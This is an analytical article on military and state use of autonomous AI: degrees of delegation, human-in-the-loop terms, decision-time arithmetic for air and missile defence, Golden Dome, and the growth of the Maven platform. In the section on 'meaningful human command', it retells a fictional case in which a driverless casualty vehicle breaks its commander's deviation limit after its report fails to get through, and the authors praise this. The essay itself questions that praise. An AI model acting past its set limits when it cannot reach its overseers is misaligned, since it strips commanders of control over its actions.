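# Military and State Use of Autonomous AI in Reconnaissance, Air Traffic Control, Cybersecurity and Command

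## The four functions and the degrees of delegation

Armed forces and state agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of four jobs: reconnaissance, air traffic control, the defence of computer networks, and military command. Delegation means that a machine takes over a step a person used to perform, whether or not a person still has to approve the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American civil air traffic control, and its design standards define automation in much the same way. In their chapter *Automation* (2003), the word means that a device independently does what a human formerly did.

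The practice is also found outside the United States. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and several Chinese experiments alongside the US Maven Smart System (Maven). Maven, a platform built by Palantir, fuses sensor data and supports targeting and command.

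Reconnaissance means finding out what is where, such as which ships are in a harbour or whether tanks have left their barracks. Satellites and drones collect more pictures than analysts can look at, and *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a public account by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, forecasts that the volume may triple within five to ten years. The agency's software marks and identifies objects in imagery and points analysts to unusual activity, and the analysts then work out what that activity means.

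Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace, called a sector, and hands every aircraft on to a colleague at the boundary. According to NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works*, a crew flying from San Francisco to Washington may talk to more than twenty controllers. Machines long ago took over one part of the job, looking for pairs of aircraft that are about to come too close. Near airports, according to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*, software discards every pair more than 40 seconds' flying time apart, projects the paths of the rest 40 seconds ahead and warns the controller if they converge. The version for high-altitude traffic between airports looks two and a half minutes ahead.

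Defending a network starts with logs, the running records that computers keep of logins, connections and errors. Software collects the logs and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Another type of program also responds, following "playbooks" that, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) explains, set out in advance which action follows which event. It can, for instance, disconnect the source of the trouble from the rest of the network.

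Command is harder to define. The official US definition of "command and control", given in MyNavyHR's *Definition of Joint Matters*, is essentially a designated commander exercising authority and direction over assigned forces. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Australian doctrine separates the two words. Command includes responsibility, accountability and leadership, while control is the narrower task of getting orders carried out. Much of the daily work is planning. To prepare one day's air operations, staff match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, then start again when a combination does not work. This produces a course of action, a detailed option specifying which forces do what, when and by which route. A machine can write the resulting order in the correct format without holding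 any of the commander's responsibility.

### Six steps in a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For military and state uses, it helps to divide "selecting" into proposing and choosing, because a program that offers a commander three routes differs from one that picks the route. Somebody also has to check the result, which makes six steps: sensing, interpreting, proposing, choosing, acting and checking.

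The table applies them to two of the cases above. The air traffic column follows the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which examined American controllers' work task by task.

| Step | Two aircraft on converging paths (US, 1998) | A suspicious event on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar system computes and displays positions | Software collects logs |
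| Interpreting | Software flags the pair | Software detects the event and raises an alert |
| Proposing | Controller, with some help from software | People, beforehand, when they write the playbook |
| Choosing | Controller | People, beforehand, when they adopt the playbook |
| Acting | Controller instructs the pilots | Software isolates the source |
| Checking | Controller, with radar software that detects deviations | Security staff investigate |

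Neither column is wholly "autonomous" or "manual". In the air traffic case, the machine does the early steps and stops. In the network case, it also acts, and a human still makes the choice, but on an earlier day, before anyone knows the details of the event.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) called it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. They also warned against confusing independence with intelligence. A toaster and a landmine both run on simple switches and work without help once a person has set them, but they perform very different tasks.

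The National Research Council found that, by 1998, automation that virtually replaced the controller was largely confined to mentally simpler tasks, such as tracking positions. Software assisted with planning, long-range prediction and conflict resolution, but the controller remained responsible. The council expected automation of these more complex tasks to be the most difficult and to bring the most revolutionary change. Newer American software is designed for such tasks. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced a contract with the company Air Space Intelligence, describes programs that predict congestion days or even months ahead from schedules, weather and airport capacity. Managers at the FAA's command center are to use the predictions when they adjust flight times and routes. The software thus interprets and proposes at a higher level than before, but on the FAA's account people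 still make the decisions.

At least one agency, the NGA, already routinely names the step it has delegated. It puts a "machine-generated" label on intelligence that no analyst has touched, its director said in June 2025, as reported in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The label shows whether a machine analysed the image or only sent out the product, so a general reading it knows whether to doubt the identification of the object or just the choice of recipients.

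### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about military AI uses another vocabulary, that of "the loop". The phrase is old: DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article by a US Army lawyer, traces it to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Three terms are now usual, and Scharre and Horowitz define them in nearly these words:

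- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can step in before the effect occurs.

All three describe what comes between choosing and acting. They don't specify who did the sensing, interpreting and proposing, and the same machine can fit different categories depending on which steps one counts. One example is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that switches on its own radar in flight, picks up a target's track and calculates how to intercept it. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out that the human is out of the loop if one considers only how the missile steers, but in the loop if one includes the pilot's decision to fire.

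The ambiguity is harmless with a missile, since everybody knows what the pilot decided. It matters more with the uncrewed "wingmen" that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted jets. The pilot is supposed to call plays, as in American football, and the aircraft decide how to carry them out. DiNapoli asks whether the play-caller is in the loop, on it, or neither, and notes that a former NATO secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. An official who says that a human decides and a critic who says that a machine does could both be telling the truth, because they would be talking about different steps.

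A second problem with "a human decides" is that it sets no standard for how the person decides. Someone who studies the evidence counts as being in the loop, and so does someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. DiNapoli cites a list by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price of nine roles that a human may play in such a system, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame, and simply keeping a job that a machine could do.

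Whether an approver meaningfully checks a machine's proposals depends partly on review capacity, the number of outputs that the available people can properly examine in a given time. If a system sends more proposals than that, the excess either waits or goes through unexamined. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, also affects how well people check proposals. Operators of guns that shoot down incoming rockets have time to do little more than press the button.

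Even a careful approver can choose only from the options on the screen, so whoever proposes those options settles part of the choice. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argue that when a machine selects the options, it narrows the choices a person perceives before any human review begins. They say that early systems in reconnaissance have already demonstrated this effect, but they offer no measurements. The reasoning holds however large the effect is, because a person cannot pick an option they never see.

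DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) should stop using the "loop" terms and ask how much control people have over the whole system, including its design and testing. He is right that the terms cannot serve as a safety standard, but they are still somewhat useful as descriptions if they specify the step they apply to. For example, one can check whether a system has a "human in the loop for firing, out of the loop for identifying the target". Leaving out the step has already misled people about the rules. Officials and commentators often cite a US requirement for a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says no such requirement exists.

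### The kinds of AI, and decision support systems

The word "AI" is as imprecise as "the loop". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) examines the military uses and shows that the faults of one kind of system often do not carry over to another. A face recognition program may misidentify people, and do so more often for some ethnic groups. A program that translates intercepted radio speech does not have this problem, but it may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat.

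Image recognition is the main kind of AI used in reconnaissance. The software learns from large numbers of pictures in which people have marked the objects. This marking is expensive; the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned to spend more than $700 million on it. Related programs search sound, radar and radio signals for patterns.

Prediction and optimisation software works mostly with numbers. It estimates where air traffic will become congested or when an engine part will fail, or it looks for a good way to allocate scarce resources under many constraints. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare assigning aircraft to missions with the scheduling that FedEx and Amazon use for parcels. Such a program can solve the problem it was given very well and still be useless if the person who specified the problem left out a constraint.

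Militaries want large language models to write summaries, briefings and draft plans, and to let officers question databases in ordinary English. AI agents go further by using software tools to carry out tasks of many steps on their own. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the Pentagon's Thunderforge project is meant to bring agents into military planning by combining language models with simulations and wargames.

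*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes how the parts could fit together in a system for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating agent receives an officer's request, splits it into subtasks and passes these to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. A human must then approve any recommendation that could affect weapons or operations. This approval comes between choosing and acting, well after the coordinating agent has split the request and thereby settled what the other agents will look into.

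Militaries usually encounter these techniques combined in an AI decision support system, which is software that gathers data, proposes options and passes on orders while a person formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clear definition in the literature and proposed six functions, all of which a system must perform to qualify.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
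|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps one body of knowledge up to date | Imagery, supply reports, weather, social media |
| Generate | Produces information for a particular user's role | Warns a supply officer which units will run short of ammunition, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer's custom screen |
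| Automate | Performs steps needed to carry out a decision | Formats an approved order and sends it to the unit |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | Removes what an ally may not see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Passes a target to the artillery's own computer, with no retyping |

Of the six steps, the list covers sensing, interpreting, proposing and much of acting. It omits choosing, as one would expect of "support", and has no separate entry for checking, although the software may well hold the data that a checker needs. Some systems do less than the list requires. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of software that merges sensor data into a common picture and recommends nothing, but still influences what a commander thinks is going on.

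### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Agencies and companies like to call a new system a backbone. The FAA applied the word to its traffic flow software in June 2026, when initial operations were still months away. Four conditions turn the claim into something one can test:

1. The system has permanent funding. In the US military this usually means a program of record, a programme with its own line in the defence budget and long-term money.
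2. People use it across the organisation and not just in a trial unit.
3. The organisation has retired the alternatives.
4. Withdrawing the system would seriously disrupt the work.

A system that meets all four is infrastructure. The owner of a system that meets only some could still drop it, even if it is popular or well funded.

In practice, a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. The US Air Force has had a funded program of record for producing its daily air orders for decades, yet Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have recently done most of the coordination behind the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. American air traffic control offers a clearer case. According to IEEE's *Air Traffic Control*, a program called En Route Automation Modernization replaced a computer from the 1970s at all 20 centers that handle high-altitude traffic over the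 continental United States. This replacement satisfies the conditions on use and on alternatives, and very probably the fourth, because the centers no longer have the old computer to go back to.

Disruption is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. The best evidence is an outage or withdrawal. Without one, an observer can check whether the people who used to do the work by hand are still on staff.

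### The evidence and the interests behind it

Much of this field is secret, and Wood and colleagues say that some of their descriptions rely on educated guesswork. The available evidence is of several kinds. Calculations of the time available show whether a person could intervene, but not whether anyone does. Laws, orders and budgets show what a government has decided to buy or forbid. Accounts of systems in use are the closest to practice, but also the most likely to be selective. Trials and experiments allow comparison, usually on a small scale and outside combat. Simulated crises test situations that no one would stage for real. Accident inquiries can draw on logs and witnesses, but only after something has gone wrong.

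Officials want to show that the money was well spent. The FAA's announcement includes praise from the transportation secretary, the head of the agency, the airlines' lobby and the chief executive of the company that won the contract, but no comment from a working controller. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), a public radio report, includes sceptics who doubt that software for airline dispatchers can scale to the whole American airspace. Vendors want to sell their products, and Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Researchers with good access can have leanings too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco know Maven better than most outsiders, acknowledge that classification limits their analysis, and recommend wider adoption.

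Critics tend to define their categories broadly. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, has argued that systems with only limited human supervision belong with those that have none. Governments at war have an incentive to define the categories narrowly. Israel defended its use of Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets, by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. Rival powers may also shape definitions to suit themselves. In 2018 China publicly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Hepworth and colleagues judge its criteria technologically and logically implausible.

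## The time available for a decision and the argument from speed

The most common justification for delegation is that people are too slow. The argument usually starts from a model of combat that John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and former fighter pilot, set out in the 1970s. Boyd described fighting as a repeating cycle in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by making sense of what it sees, decides, and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster acts on current information while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has changed. Many military writers conclude that the faster side wins. Hepworth and colleagues see AI as a key way to speed up the cycle, and argue that direct human control cancels the gain.

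In terms of the six steps, observing is sensing, orienting is interpreting, and deciding covers both proposing and choosing. There is no separate stage for checking, so a side notices its mistake only when it next observes, after it has already acted.

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) makes an extreme version of the argument from speed, claiming that any military that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. His claim depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 at the latest.

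Some recent air defence failures fit the model badly. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how drones flew over an American air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them and had more than two weeks to decide what to do, but it could not establish why they were there, and nobody had the authority to act. The next month, a drone killed three soldiers at a US outpost in Jordan after arriving just as a friendly drone was returning. Faster identification might have helped in that case.

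### Two calculations

The time left for a person is whatever remains of the warning time once the machines have taken their share:

*time left for a person = warning time − (time to detect + time to transmit + time to act)*

A sea-skimming missile flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The radar can first detect it at roughly 4.12 × (√h + √m) kilometres, where h and m are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that distance is about 28 km. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers it in about 93 seconds.

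The deductions in the table are invented: 10 seconds to confirm the track, 3 to pass it to the weapon, and 30 for the ship's own missile to launch and reach the target.

| Case | Warning time | Deductions | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, one shot | 93 s | 43 s | 50 s |
| 300 m/s, with time kept for a second shot | 93 s | 73 s | 20 s |
| 900 m/s, one shot | 31 s | 43 s | Nothing (12 s short) |

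Fifty seconds is enough for a trained officer to look at one track and approve a shot. If ten missiles arrive together, the officer has five seconds for each. No officer could approve a shot against the faster missile in time unless the ship's equipment became quicker.

A different calculation applies when the items keep coming and no single one has a deadline:

*reviewers needed = items per hour × hours per check*

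Suppose software flags 120 objects an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. The unit then needs six people checking at all times. If a better version flags 1,200 an hour, the unit needs 60 people, or the same six must cut each check to 18 seconds. These are averages, and a real unit would need more people because objects arrive in bunches. The unit can fix a shortage of reviewers by hiring more of them or flagging fewer objects, but hiring can't lengthen the time a missile takes to arrive.

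### Aegis and Patriot

Short decision times were a problem in air defence decades before anyone spoke of AI agents. The US military began automating air defence after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a paper by a former US deputy secretary of defence. By the early 1970s the Navy knew that its older weapons could not cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalls in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*.

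The result was Aegis, a warship combat system that can track more than 100 targets. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill". NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command, sets out a sequence in which operators still select the weapon. For raids that would overwhelm them, Aegis also has an automatic mode in which it picks and engages targets by itself, with the crew on the loop. The crew shape its behaviour beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, refers to "doctrine" that people enter by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. This doctrine serves the same purpose as playbooks in network defence.

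The semi-automatic and automatic modes of the Army's Patriot, a ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, differ little on paper. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) maps both modes onto Boyd's cycle, where they differ only at the "decide" step. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise Patriot to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

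Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for some 35 years, traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where a track may well be a friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Patriot then faced Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley accepts that such engagements are "too complex and time-limited" for a person in the loop. But he objects that success against Scuds led the Army to trust the automatic mode generally, including against other targets, although early studies had found it too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft. Operators also had few points at which they could influence the mode short of stopping it.

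Very short deadlines don't always rule out human approval. The guns that protect US bases from rockets and mortars have even less time to respond than Patriot, but Scharre reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a person still approves each target. The software tracks friendly aircraft and creates no-fire sectors around them, which it can do more precisely than a human. The operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses the button, which provides a last but limited safeguard against unforeseen situations.

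### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield with some of its interceptors in orbit, now raises the same question on a far larger scale. In written testimony to the Senate in April, its director, General Michael Guetlein (2026), put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. He promised that the shield would "expand decision space" but did not address who would decide to fire.

Statements about the human role in Golden Dome differ. One Pentagon official expects AI to "rapidly present options to decision-makers" (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026), which suggests a person in the loop. An executive of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton wants to move that person onto the loop (quoted in Defense One, 2025). Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says the system must decide without human input (Sherman,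 *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025). In September 2026 Guetlein took a position that covers nearly all of these, saying the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates.

The deadline most often cited is 90 seconds. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used that figure for a hypothetical Chinese hypersonic missile in a podcast that SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes. His testimony to senators, in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, makes clear that he means the period just after launch, before the missile separates into decoys and several munitions, not the time until impact. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour.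 Defences that strike later have more time but must pick the warhead out of the decoys. The 90 seconds are therefore a hard limit only for a country that has decided to shoot from orbit just after launch.

The first formula leaves such a country very little time to decide. If sensors needed 30 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor needed 50 to reach the missile, ten seconds would remain. Gopalaswamy and Dant add that in a large attack hundreds of missiles might rise together, each within reach of several interceptors for a short time. A person or a machine has to assign interceptors to missiles, and they see no time for a human to decide on each shot. They support the programme, so they lack an opponent's motive to exaggerate the problem.

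Michael regards such a response as low-risk because it happens in space and targets something already attacking. That holds if the machine has identified the object correctly, but the work on identification is unfinished. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might be used to tell decoys from missiles and choose the weapon. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the Pentagon was still looking for AI to do this sorting in September 2026. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests dealt with command software and the links between sensors and weapons. The Army's work is at an earlier stage. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), its missile programme chief, Frank Lozano, says the service must define what operators do at each terminal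 and which data they act on before it can write down the rules behind their decisions and turn them into code.

### Three sources of haste

The pressure to decide quickly has three sources, though officials often speak of it as one. The first is physical limits, such as the horizon, a missile's speed and the few minutes its engine burns. The second is the opponent, who may attack in large numbers or change position before a force's staff can respond. The third is the volume of work the force has set itself, and this is the only one that leaves it a choice of pace.

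One way to distinguish kinds of time pressure is by the effect of waiting an hour. In that time, an incoming missile would hit the ship and an opponent's tanks would cross the river, but a self-imposed list of targets would still be there, though somewhat out of date.

In connection with Dynamic Front 26, a NATO artillery exercise in February 2026, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter gave two figures for a European war (Military Times, *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily*, 2026). His forces would have to stop 600 to 1,200 missiles and attack drones a day, a number that depends on the enemy and is based on the attacks on Ukraine. They would also have to find, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets a day, a number the US Army set itself and which Carpenter said was meant to assert dominance.

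Another officer, Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, called 1,500 targets a day "beyond the human scope" and said that the answer was AI and automation. Fifteen hundred a day is 62.5 an hour. If a person needed ten minutes to review each target before a strike, 11 reviewers on duty would be enough. At two hours each, it would take 125, which is a lot for a headquarters but not beyond human scope. Pickler's claim is stronger for the work that comes earlier, because following 1,500 objects continuously through large volumes of sensor data would overwhelm any staff. His argument supports delegating sensing and interpreting to machines, but gives much less support for letting them choose what to strike.

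It is not always clear whether the opponent's speed or one's own ambition sets the pace of attack. Mobile launchers drive away, and an army that strikes too few of them may face more missiles the next day. Carpenter's own reasoning was about deterrence. Still, commanders decide how many strikes to make, even at a rate as high as the more than 13,000 in 38 days that Lacey says Maven made possible in Iran. They could make fewer and check each more thoroughly. If they think the war does not allow this, they should argue that case directly instead of relying on "machine speed" as a justification.

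The argument from speed is least disputed when physics limits the time for a decision. According to Michael, Anthropic, the AI company that fell out with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, was willing to make an exception for the missile scenario. It objected to permitting such weapons in general, arguing that today's AI systems are not reliable enough. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

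### Ways to gain time

Better-placed sensors can lengthen warning time. On an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the radar from the worked example would detect the same missile at about 235 km, giving 13 minutes of warning instead of a minute and a half. Satellites can detect missiles from even further away. A participant in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* discussion says that the president needs more time and more options, and this seems to be how Golden Dome is meant to "expand decision space". A shield that stops the first missiles lets a president wait before deciding whether to retaliate. The interceptor's operator gains no time from this and may lose their own decision altogether. Opponents also respond to better defences. Guetlein's testimony lists manoeuvring weapons, decoys and North Korean solid-fuel missiles that can launch with less warning, and opponents can also target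 the aircraft and satellites.

Deliberate delay had a famous success on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites. Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place, and answers that it would have done whatever it was programmed to do. But Petrov had minutes, and his task was only to report an attack. Delay can be dangerous when the task is to shoot missiles down, as it was for Patriot. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every engagement. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often come too fast for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily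 no more missiles came.

People can approve the rules in advance when they cannot approve each shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant want this for Golden Dome, and they ask who would move Guetlein's slider from human approval to automation, who would decide that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the machine should not carry out. They point to Israel's civil defence command, which issues a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, with no human in between, because it wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. The comparison is less reassuring than they make it sound, because a false launch may destroy something, whereas a false siren only sends people to a shelter.

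Pre-approved limits also work only in situations that their drafters foresaw, and an enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It calls for certification before the government awards the contract. Patriot's all-or-nothing mode supports this argument, because a crew could not add points of intervention that the designers had left out.

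The remaining option is to reduce the workload. This requires no extra equipment, and in the second formula it has the same effect as hiring more people. It doesn't help against an incoming raid, because the enemy decides how large the raid is.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose to resolve the conflict by replacing "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, which diplomats and lawyers have long asked for, with "meaningful human command". They define control broadly as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and the ability to intervene. Their alternative is modelled on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. A commander would give the machine a purpose, limits and conditions for reporting back, and the machine would act on its own within them.

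They illustrate the idea with a fictional story in which a driverless vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. After comparing three routes, the commander orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves. The authors regard this as the kind of initiative expected from a good human subordinate.

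The story is weak support for limits, because the machine exceeded the commander's limit the first time it mattered and got approval only afterward. That may well be right with a casualty on board, but with a weapon, the same design would mean that jamming the radio gives the machine more freedom. The story also gives little support to the argument from speed, because a dead radio link, not a lack of time, separates the commander from the decision. The paper acknowledges that the mutual trust on which mission command rests does not carry over to machines. Unlike a machine, a soldier who exceeds orders has a career and a conscience at stake.

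The crew of an Aegis ship already exercise command in this sense when they enter doctrine, and it may be the only kind of human authority that missile defence leaves time for. Its value depends on whether the limits still hold when nobody can be reached.

### When two fast systems meet

Scharre worries more about two automated forces reacting to each other than about a machine dealing with one enemy missile or target list. His example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs responded to the sale and to one another. Later investigators disputed the cause, and prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation. Scharre holds that the trading programs at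 least made the crash worse.

A military version might begin with one country's system shooting down a drone that it misidentifies as an attacker. The other country's system registers an attack and carries out a response that its commanders approved months ago. The first system now detects real incoming missiles. Both systems have followed their rules, and nobody has decided to start a war. Guetlein's sliding scale could make this worse, because it removes people from the decision when a threat accelerates, and a false alarm looks like an accelerating threat.

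Scharre argues that the damage from a malfunction depends on the weapon's power, rate of engagement, ammunition and range, and on how long people take to intervene. Identical systems are likely to share the same flaw, so many may fail together. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that AI may accelerate crises and leave fewer chances to de-escalate.

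Scharre supports this theory with an analogy, but offers no case of two armed forces falling into such a spiral. The analogy is loose in places, because trading programs can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while missiles take minutes to fly and launchers run out of them. A system that only shoots down incoming weapons also gives an opponent less to respond to than one that strikes back. The danger is greatest where states automate retaliation or let a defensive system hit targets over someone else's territory, as an interceptor in orbit would when it attacks a missile just after launch.

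After 2010 regulators strengthened the stock market's "circuit breakers", which halt trading for everyone when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that war has no arbiter who can pause the fighting for both sides. A country that stops its own systems first leaves itself exposed if the attack is real. In 1983 Moscow could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched the five missiles, but Scharre doubts that the answer would have helped, because the United States would have denied it either way.

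## United States orders, contracts and budgets

Maven began small, and US orders, contracts and budgets record most of the steps in its growth. Several of the important documents became public only because an official leaked them or a company sued.

### From Project Maven to the Feinberg memo

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to obtain software that could detect and track objects in pictures from aircraft and satellites. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Maven Smart System is one product of the project. In 2022 the Pentagon split the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handled image recognition, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's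 licences.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract was meant to give thousands of people at five combatant commands access to the tools. These commands are the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing future demand. A ceiling is the most the government may order, which can be much more than it spends. It is also unclear how much of the new ceiling is for the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* treats the whole increase as money for the system, but CSIS says that work on the system joined the larger contract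 only in autumn 2025.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a more lasting arrangement than a contract, which can expire. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop, he said the change would turn Maven from "a promising initiative" into an "enduring, joint, and fully supported capability". He moved its administration from the NGA to the AI office. He also tied it to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the US aim of linking all sensors, forces and commanders, and asked for a plan that might put Maven inside a single CJADC2 office.

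The deadline for making Maven a program of record was 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met it. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as an instruction. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) likewise referred only to a directive. Some commentators, however, had begun to treat the status as fact within weeks of the memo.

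Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the Georgetown study of Maven, told DefenseScoop that the new status signals to the armed services that they should take over training and maintenance, which had lagged. But she attributes Maven's rapid growth to how little structure it had, and wonders whether the change will stifle the innovation that made it popular.

The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a second platform for managing battles. That is more than Maven's entire contract ceiling, but CSIS does not say how much would go to each platform, and Congress must approve the request before it provides any money.

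### Users and new uses

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. According to Harper, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran. Palantir says that the user base had already been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 by January and 127,000 by September. The figures therefore don't show that the war sped up the growth, though it may have changed who signed up.

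Mazol didn't define "user", and having an account is not the same as using the software regularly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps has told its units to give Maven accounts to all authorised personnel under a licence that took effect on 1 October 2026. This could add many thousands of people to the user count before any of them has worked with the software.

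Maven has also spread beyond intelligence and targeting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, says it now handles data on logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. The war had exposed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, included Maven in its plans in November. The plan describes an intended use, not a system in service.

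Secure computing power may limit how far this goes. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, because commercial data centres cannot train models on classified data. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund data centres of its own.

Spending and user counts show how committed a force is to the software, but not how well the software performs. A force would open accounts for everyone if it had found the software excellent, but also if its commanders had ordered everyone to adopt it.

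### The January memorandum and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon also changed the terms on which it buys AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows.

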